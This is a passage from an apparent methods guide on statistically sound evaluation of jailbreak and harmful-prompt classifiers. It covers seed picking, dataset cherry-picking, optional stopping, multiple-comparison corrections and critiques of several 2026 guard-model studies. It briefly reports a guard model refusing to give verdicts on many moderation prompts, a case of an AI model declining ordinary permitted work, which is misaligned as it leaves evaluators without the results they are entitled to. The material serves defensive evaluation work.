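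If scores are normally distributed, the best of five seeds is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean. For DistilBERT in PIDS-Bench, reporting only the best seed would lower the reported FPR on the public hard benign prompts by about 7 points, as much as the extra training data appeared to lower it. Roth found that picking the best seed raised the AUROC of random forests by 0.012 with five seeds and 0.026 with 100. It made no difference for logistic regression, which gives the same model with every seed. The size of the effect is uncertain, because with ten seeds the gain was 0.016 in this experiment and 0.045 in another of Roth's.

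The remedy is to report the mean across seeds and the result for each seed. A developer can still deploy the model from the best seed if they choose it on validation data and then test it once. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) counts this kind of selection as a safe use of seeds, but finds risky uses in more than half of 85 language-processing articles.

Developers can make a classifier look better by choosing a favourable ratio of harmful to benign prompts or a favourable set of datasets. A's developer could publish the balanced F1, B's developer could publish F1 with 1% harmful prompts, and each classifier would appear to win. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows how a method deliberately designed to offer no real improvement can appear to beat a standard one on 20 hand-picked datasets. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) found that new methods win less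 often as their developers include more datasets or more rival methods. Evaluators should fix the data sources and the proportions of harmful prompts in advance, report every dataset they tested, and publish the counts so that readers can try other ratios.

Tuning only one's own method can make it look better than its rivals when it isn't. In one of Roth's experiments, one side picked the best of ten configurations by test score, while the other took a configuration at random from the same pool. The first side's AUROC was 0.040 higher on average, a gap that could easily be mistaken for a better method. Unequal computing time has a similar effect. In a comparison described in *Winning by Peeking* (2026), two rival tools had a strict time limit that the paper's own tool could exceed, and the resulting p-values were extreme but meaningless.

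Each classifier should get the same number of settings to try, the same validation prompts and the same amount of compute. If a general-purpose model is used as a jailbreak guard, the wording of the question it is given should get equal effort too. For the ranking, tuning every classifier equally may matter more than tuning them perfectly. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on image and text tasks and found that tuning on the test set raised scores but barely changed the ranking when every model got the same advantage. The raised scores still shouldn't be used as estimates of performance.

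Adding runs until a difference appears raises the chance of a false positive. If two classifiers are equally good and an evaluator tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of prompts, stopping at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. With ten batches, it is about 19%. Adding random splits of one pool is worse because they add no new prompts.

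The simplest remedy is to fix the number of prompts and runs in advance. If each prompt takes a lot of resources to run, an evaluator can use a test designed for early stopping. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, calculate at each step the probability that the full planned test would find a difference, assuming no difference between the classifiers in the remaining results. The evaluator stops early only if that probability is high enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) discusses stopping once the estimate is precise enough, whichever classifier is ahead. Early stopping requires the prompts to be in random order, because the early results from a file sorted by source would come from one kind of attack.

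Trying different analyses on the same data also produces more false positives. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), language models analysed experiments with no true effect and could revise their method over ten rounds. They found a "significant" effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, instead of the expected 5%. When they had to fix each round's method before seeing that round's data, the rate fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%.

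**Dropping failed folds.** A fold can fail because training crashed or because the classifier flagged nothing. Skipping such folds can raise the average F1 a lot, as Forman and Scholz show with an example. The same problem arises with individual prompts when a guard model writes out its verdicts, because some responses contain no readable verdict. In BELLS-O, this happened with gpt-oss-20b on 19.7% of the input moderation prompts, mostly because it refused to answer. The larger gpt-oss-120b had a jailbreak detection rate 18.5 points higher than gpt-oss-20b's when Waibl and colleagues left out written refusals, but only 11.1 points higher when they counted refusals as flags.

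Evaluators should report how many folds or prompts failed for each classifier. They can rerun a crashed fold with the same seed. If a guard gives no verdict, they should score the prompt as blocked or allowed, depending on what the application would do with it.

### Comparing several classifiers at once

Four classifiers make six pairs. If all four are equally good and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false discovery at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's correction gives the same protection but finds at least as many real differences:

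1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by m, the next by m − 1, and so on.
3. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, raise it to match. Cap all values at 1.

Suppose we add classifiers C and D to the example and compare false alarms on the same benign prompts:

| Pair | p-value | Multiplied by | Holm | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | 0.001 | 6 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
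| A and B | 0.004 | 5 | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| C and D | 0.012 | 4 | 0.048 | 0.072 |
| B and C | 0.015 | 3 | 0.048 | 0.090 |
| A and D | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 | 1 |
| A and C | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |

Four differences are significant with Holm's correction and two with Bonferroni's. The adjusted p-value for the difference between B and C would be 0.045, but step 3 raises it to 0.048. An evaluator who also tests the TPRs should put all 12 p-values in one list.

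Correcting for multiple comparisons makes it even harder to reach significance with few seeds. With five seeds, the lowest possible p-value in a Wilcoxon test is 0.0625, which rises to 0.375 when multiplied by six. *GRAPHNETZ* (da Costa and Modenesi, 2026) points out that with ten seeds the lowest corrected value is about 0.012.

Waibl and colleagues compared the five guards with the highest detection rates on harmful requests, which makes ten pairs. Four of the ten p-values are below 0.05, but only two differences remain significant after Bonferroni's correction. Holm's correction gives the same two, both with an adjusted p-value of 0.020. However, the five guards were chosen from 24 using the same prompts, and Waibl and colleagues note that neither difference would remain significant after a correction for all 276 possible pairs.

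### How three papers from 2026 report variation

*Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* gives means and standard deviations over five folds for seven classifiers. Six have accuracies between 90.7% and 91.3%, with standard deviations of about one point. A reader can infer that these six perform similarly on the training conversations, but can't rank them.

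The study also names random forest as the best classifier on the held-out test. It got 253 of 281 prompts right, while naive Bayes got 252 and the sixth-best classifier 247. The study reports no intervals for these results. Random forest caught 50 of the 61 jailbreaks, which gives a Wilson interval of 71% to 90%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the 281 prompts come from only 11 conversations. Only the plain decision tree, with 232 correct, looks clearly different from the other classifiers. The standard deviations across folds can't show how any of the classifiers would do with other students.

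*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (Luo and Gowda, 2026) studies detectors that use a language model's outputs instead of its prompts. Luo and Gowda generated one to five outputs per prompt and computed 95% bootstrap intervals for the share of prompts that led to a harmful output. The intervals support their finding that weakly aligned models produce harmful outputs more often, but don't account for labelling errors, which could be common because simple rules assigned the labels. The share rises with more outputs per prompt partly because a prompt counts if any of its outputs is harmful.

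The detector scores need intervals more, but have none. With three outputs per prompt, a word-frequency detector had these results:

| Model that wrote the outputs | Harmful cases | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| distilgpt2 | 16 | 0.702 | 0.180 |
| Gemma | 4 | 0.670 | 0.051 |

Luo and Gowda report that about 2% of the Gemma cases are harmful. Four cases are harmful, which implies about 200 in total. With so few harmful cases, an AUROC of 0.670 has a standard error of about 0.15, so the detector might be no better than chance. The AUPRCs are weak evidence for their conclusion that detection gets worse as models become better aligned, because the chance level also falls, from about 0.08 to 0.02, and both scores are between two and three times the chance level.

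BELLS-O reports its results the most carefully of the three. Waibl and colleagues ran nearly every content moderation test five times, and the standard deviation of accuracy was never above 0.74 points. They also calculated Wilson intervals, which were wider than the run-to-run intervals for every system. Qwen3Guard's detection rate, for example, was 94.9% ± 0.0 over five runs, but its Wilson interval was 93.4% to 96.1%. Most systems ran at temperature 0, which nearly removes random word choice, so their results varied little between runs.

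Repeating a test on one occasion also doesn't show changes over time. GPT-5.2's detection rate on input moderation had an interval of only ±0.6 points over the five runs, but it was 4.3 points lower than in a run about six months earlier. Waibl and colleagues couldn't identify the reason.

Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 benign prompts, but its true FPR could be as high as 1.3%. If 1% of prompts were harmful, its precision could then be as low as 43%. The benign prompts are also clearly harmless, so a reader can't infer the FPR on borderline requests.

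Waibl and colleagues ran the jailbreak tests only once and assume that results vary little between runs there too. They do adjust for related prompts, which made two of ten differences between the leading systems non-significant. One of their datasets has roughly 8,200 harmful prompts, all built from ten base requests. They estimate a design effect of about 53, so these prompts give about as much information as 155 independent ones.

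Waibl and colleagues define their groups by detection rate alone, which leaves only Lakera Guard in the "top group" for jailbreaks. It caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of benign prompts, many of them harmless requests in jailbreak wording. If 1% of prompts were harmful and the rest were like these benign ones, about 1.2% of its flags would be correct, compared with 1% if it flagged prompts at random.
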